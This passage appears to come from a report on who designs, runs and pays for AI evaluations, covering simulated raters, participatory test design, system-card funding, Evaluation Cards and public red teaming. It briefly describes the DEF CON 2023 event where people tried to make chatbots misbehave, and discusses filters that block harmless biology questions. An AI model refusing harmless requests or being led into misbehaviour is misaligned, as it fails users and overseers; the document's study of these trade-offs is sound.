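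The practical problems persisted in more recent experiments. Wang and colleagues had nine models predict whether a given person would find a text offensive. The models' balanced accuracy was 58.7% without the person's traits and at most 58.9% with them, where guessing would give 50%. When the models also reasoned about how the traits might matter, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.30 for demographic groups, and from 0.43 to 0.54 for all raters together. The models were better at estimating what people in general think than what a particular group thinks, although estimating a group's views is harder and more useful here.

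The two commercial models in that experiment were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Orlikowski and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The most capable models of late 2026 may do better, but to find out, an evaluator would have to compare them with real members of each group and repeat the comparison as attitudes change.

### When people question the categories

Raters, human or simulated, normally choose from labels that somebody else has written. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) let the people being measured comment on the labels. The researchers had used GPT-5.1 to label sentences from recordings of US pupils working on maths problems together. The categories came from education research and adult experts, and the experts also supplied the answers used to check the model. Four eighth-grade pupils, usually aged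 13 or 14, then reviewed the labels for their own conversations.

The children agreed with most of the model's labels, but some of their objections had nothing to do with its accuracy. The model labelled one girl's remark "Math pisses me off" as off-task. She replied that she was talking about maths, "but not in a good way". The model labelled a boy's remark "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason" as both a claim and a disagreement. He explained that he was guessing, and asked why there was no label for a guess. Without that label, even a model that matched the experts perfectly could not have marked his remark as a guess.

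The four pupils found a category that the adults had overlooked. One classroom is too small a sample to show how common such gaps are, and the people being measured can be wrong about some labels. For example, a teacher may have good reason to separate complaints about maths from attempts to solve a problem.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, involved people before settling on the criteria. They asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to write prompts for an image generator, judge the resulting pictures of their own cultures, and discuss them in workshops. The researchers did not define "good representation". From the discussions they derived five things that participants looked for:

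- **Incorrectness:** the picture gets a real object wrong, such as Colombo's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness:** something expected is absent, such as beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka.
- **Specificity:** a detail belongs to a different region or culture, such as the wrong style of sari.
- **Coherence:** the elements do not fit together, as when people go boating at a Sikh temple.
- **Connotation:** the picture suggests a stereotype, as when every Pakistani man has a beard.

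An automatic comparison with photographs might catch the wrong tower, but catching the other faults requires knowing more about how people live. A Kashmiri participant pointed out that adding women in hijabs might make a picture more diverse elsewhere, but would only show the majority where she lived. Pakistani participants also disagreed with each other. Some wanted fewer women in traditional clothes, saying such pictures made the country look backward, while others said most women dressed this way. The score for the same picture would therefore depend on which side an evaluator asked.

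## Who decides what the most capable models are tested for

The developer of the Portuguese hate-speech detector knows what it is for and roughly whose posts it will check. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build many different applications, so its developer doesn't know what it will be used for or by whom. One model may be used to explain tax letters in Luanda and mark homework in Lisbon. Bergman and colleagues concluded that a representative evaluation of such a model is probably infeasible, because it would have to cover too many groups and situations.

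Suppose people use a chatbot in 100 languages for 50 kinds of task. A test with 400 examples for each of the 5,000 combinations would need two million in total, and more if the developer also wanted separate scores by country or age. The model could answer them all fairly quickly, but people who know each language and subject would have to write and check the examples, and users would keep finding new tasks.

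As a fallback, Bergman and colleagues propose testing for the groups and uses that seem likely, and reporting what the test leaves out. If a model handles Mozambican Portuguese badly, a company that wants to build a hate-speech detector on it can learn this from the test before its own product has the same fault. Such tests also help outsiders understand models whose developers disclose little about the training data.

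Tests normally cover only part of what they could, as a driving test covers only some roads, so somebody has to choose which part. A developer who declines to choose because they want to keep the model general still ends up with test material that favours some groups and uses.

### Whom a better test serves

Finding more faults improves a product, and Bergman and colleagues point out that this ultimately serves whoever owns, develops or deploys it. The people in the test data have no say in whether the product should exist, which features it has or what counts as working well, and more data about them does not change this. In the United States, African American communities are over-represented in some predictive policing systems, yet have no meaningful power over how those systems are designed or evaluated.

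Bergman and colleagues describe what is missing by borrowing from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation to citizen control. A similar ladder for representation would run from exclusion through tokenism and real inclusion to community control. Bergman and colleagues call presence in test data the "bare-minimum".

An owner's interests often coincide with other people's, as when companies reduced the errors that Gender Shades exposed. The argument about power matters most when a fault is expensive to fix or embarrassing to publish, because the owner then has a reason not to look for it. It is also unclear who would be in control at the top of the ladder. Brazilians and Mozambicans might want different limits in the same detector, and the users of a popular chatbot cannot easily make decisions as a community.

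### Who runs and pays for the tests

Developers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given time, usually describe their tests in a system card published with the model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, developers ran 68% themselves and outsiders ran about 166, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Funding for outside evaluation comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

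These figures depend on what evaluators and funders disclose, and a quick benchmark run counts the same as months of expert work. The figures also don't show who designed each test, since developers often run benchmarks that other people wrote.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The comparison does not account for chance, and the organisations may have used different settings, but a reader who sees only one score cannot tell how much it depends on who ran the test.

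Developers and outsiders also pay attention to different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models to 248 later sources, mostly from third parties (organisations other than the developer). It scored them on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 if it left out a topic and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand and interpret the results. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

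Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each topic, so those papers were bound to cover it in some detail, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, which is weak evidence of how good the test was.

Comparing developers' reports with each other over time avoids the first problem. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The score for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the following quarter. These averages are unstable, and the 2022 figures cover only four models. Still, of the ten people from model developers whom the researchers interviewed, one said that developers played down bias because of the political climate, and another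 said that companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

Third parties cannot fill every gap. Only developers can report authoritatively where their training data came from, what infrastructure they used, what a model cost, and how they treated data labellers and content moderators. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the treatment of these workers. Outsiders also have trouble judging a developer's internal safeguards. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations of frontier models have not included access to the developer's live internal systems.

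Illinois's SB 315 now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Because the developer does the hiring, an auditor who wants to keep the contract may have a reason to be lenient. Evaluators have proposed some protection against this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside.

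### Proposals for sharing the task

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, sets out four ways to organise the development of tests.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | High cost, little help to outside evaluators |
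| A government institute with hired experts | Specialist skills, easier oversight, access to classified information | High cost, more coordination |
| A third party with a grant | Room to experiment and repeat others' work, a larger pool of evaluators | Less quality control, less public accountability |
| The AI company | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing who should develop a test. An institute would first work out who is able to develop it, looking at skills, money, and access to the model and to classified information. It would then ask who is suitable, considering how urgent the test is, whether the candidate has an incentive to prevent the risk, and whether a public body could verify that the test works. They also suggest that government institutes negotiate access to models on behalf of third parties,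 to make those parties less dependent on AI companies.

None of these considerations is about whether the people a model affects have a say in what it is tested for. Government institutes are at least accountable to the public, but only in their own countries, and an American model also affects people in Mozambique.

Evaluation Cards are meant to make published results easier to interpret. The reporting checklist behind them covers who built and ran a test, who is affected, whom the evaluators consulted and which decisions depend on the result. But the working platform, which collects most of its information automatically, has no field for consultation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues mostly left out decisions about process because published sources rarely record them and evaluators have tended not to fill in extra forms. Also, of the 52 papers they reviewed for the checklist, 38 addressed developers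 and only one addressed users.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, involves the public in writing tests. Its platform, Weval, turns people's priorities into questions and scoring criteria. The project's *Democracy and AI* describes a process in which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed political bias in AI. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70% agreement across political groups on what counts as bias. In Sri Lanka, the project worked with local organisations to test chatbots on practical questions before the 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context.

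This account comes from the organisation itself, which is not fully independent of the developers either. Google's charitable arm helps fund it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI are among its partners.

Government evaluators have so far given little guidance on participation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, does not mention affected groups or consulting them in its July 2026 *Best Practice* guidance. The guidance covers existing automated tests and excludes how to build new ones, so the omission does not mean that the network's members oppose consultation.

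But evaluators who choose among existing tests are also deciding what to test. The network advises them to start from a clear purpose and, especially when working for private firms, to consider business and policy objectives. In its example of hiring software, a business may care more about not missing strong candidates or more about filtering out weak ones. Like the rail company example, this leaves out the applicants. The network does warn that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, a particular risk for harms that depend on culture and context.

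### What public red teaming is for

In August 2023, people at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in the United States, tried to make chatbots from leading developers misbehave. The White House had announced the developers' participation that May. Researchers who observed the event and interviewed 28 people involved in red teaming found that practitioners usually had two roles for the public in mind.

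The public's instrumental role is to help developers improve their products. A developer can turn people's attempts into a dataset, or into a measure such as how often the model refuses harmless requests. The public's other role is deliberative, and it is to help oversee AI. Participants start from a particular bad answer and discuss what they want from the technology and how to hold its makers to account.

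Suppose a participant gets a chatbot to give the wrong date for a local election. The developer can add the question to its tests and reduce such errors, but this doesn't settle whether the chatbot should answer questions about voting at all, or who is responsible when it gets them wrong. A public discussion could consider both issues.

The design of an event affects the kind of feedback it produces. Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge launched in July 2023, collected from the public examples of failures in image generators. A February 2024 event in Greenwood, Tulsa, put more emphasis on collaboration and on how AI might be used in important areas of Black life. STELA and HUMAINE were closer to the instrumental kind, since participants gave opinions and preferences but did not decide what developers would do with them.

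### Expertise, secrecy and cost

The main objection to wider participation is that the most serious tests need specialists and secrecy. Few people could write a good test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and publishing the questions could be dangerous. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government institutes develop the most sensitive of these tests themselves.

They also warn against overestimating how much of this work requires a security clearance. Testing how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems doesn't require classified information. They recommend funding several third parties to develop biological tests of this kind and cyberattack tests that need no special access to the model, and possibly requiring companies to develop some too. This would bring in more experts, though not necessarily the wider public.

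Even when the questions have to stay secret, deciding what to do with the results takes more than expertise. Suppose a filter has two settings. The strict one blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests and 2% of harmless ones, and the loose one blocks 90% and 0.1%. If people ask a million harmless biology questions a month, the strict setting blocks 20,000 of them and the loose one blocks 1,000. Specialists can estimate these rates and how much damage an attack might do. But it is a value judgement how many students and researchers should go without an answer to reduce that risk, and people with no training in biology can help make it if someone explains the estimates to them.

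The philosopher John Dewey made a similar argument against the journalist Walter Lippmann about a century ago. Lippmann thought modern life was too complex for ordinary citizens to have an informed opinion on every public question. Dewey accepted that experts should conduct the inquiry, but believed the public could judge what the findings meant for common concerns.

This reply works better for choosing which risks to test than for setting thresholds. If the reasons behind an estimate are secret, a public panel setting a threshold has to trust the experts who produced the estimate. Choosing which risks deserve attention usually requires less secret information. A panel could reasonably ask developers to test their models' advice on welfare claims or suicidal thoughts as carefully as they test for help with weapons. Deciding who should sit on such a panel is harder when the danger, such as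 a pandemic, could affect everyone.

Participation also costs money, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that third-party evaluators are often short of resources. But asking people about priorities is much cheaper than having them write and judge a whole test. Paying 1,000 participants $20 an hour for three hours each would cost $60,000, before recruitment, moderators and translation. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a university group might need a grant, which again raises the question of who pays.

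Consultation that changes nothing is a harder problem. A developer can hold a public event, collect suggestions and then release the model as planned. The event may even do harm if it makes the decision look more legitimate than it was. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that its evaluations influenced model tuning and release planning in 2025, but it doesn't name any model that changed as a result.

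One remedy is for developers to make commitments in advance. The Evaluation Cards checklist includes a question about which results would trigger which actions, such as holding back a release, and recommends registering plans publicly before building and running a test. If a developer also published what people had asked for, outsiders could check whether it kept its commitments. When Reuel, Chim and colleagues analysed their data, none of the 635 benchmark entries on the platform included a link to a registered plan, though the platform was new.

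A published commitment would still leave the decision with the developer. To move further up Arnstein's ladder, affected people, or a body acting for them, would need the power to require a test or delay a release.
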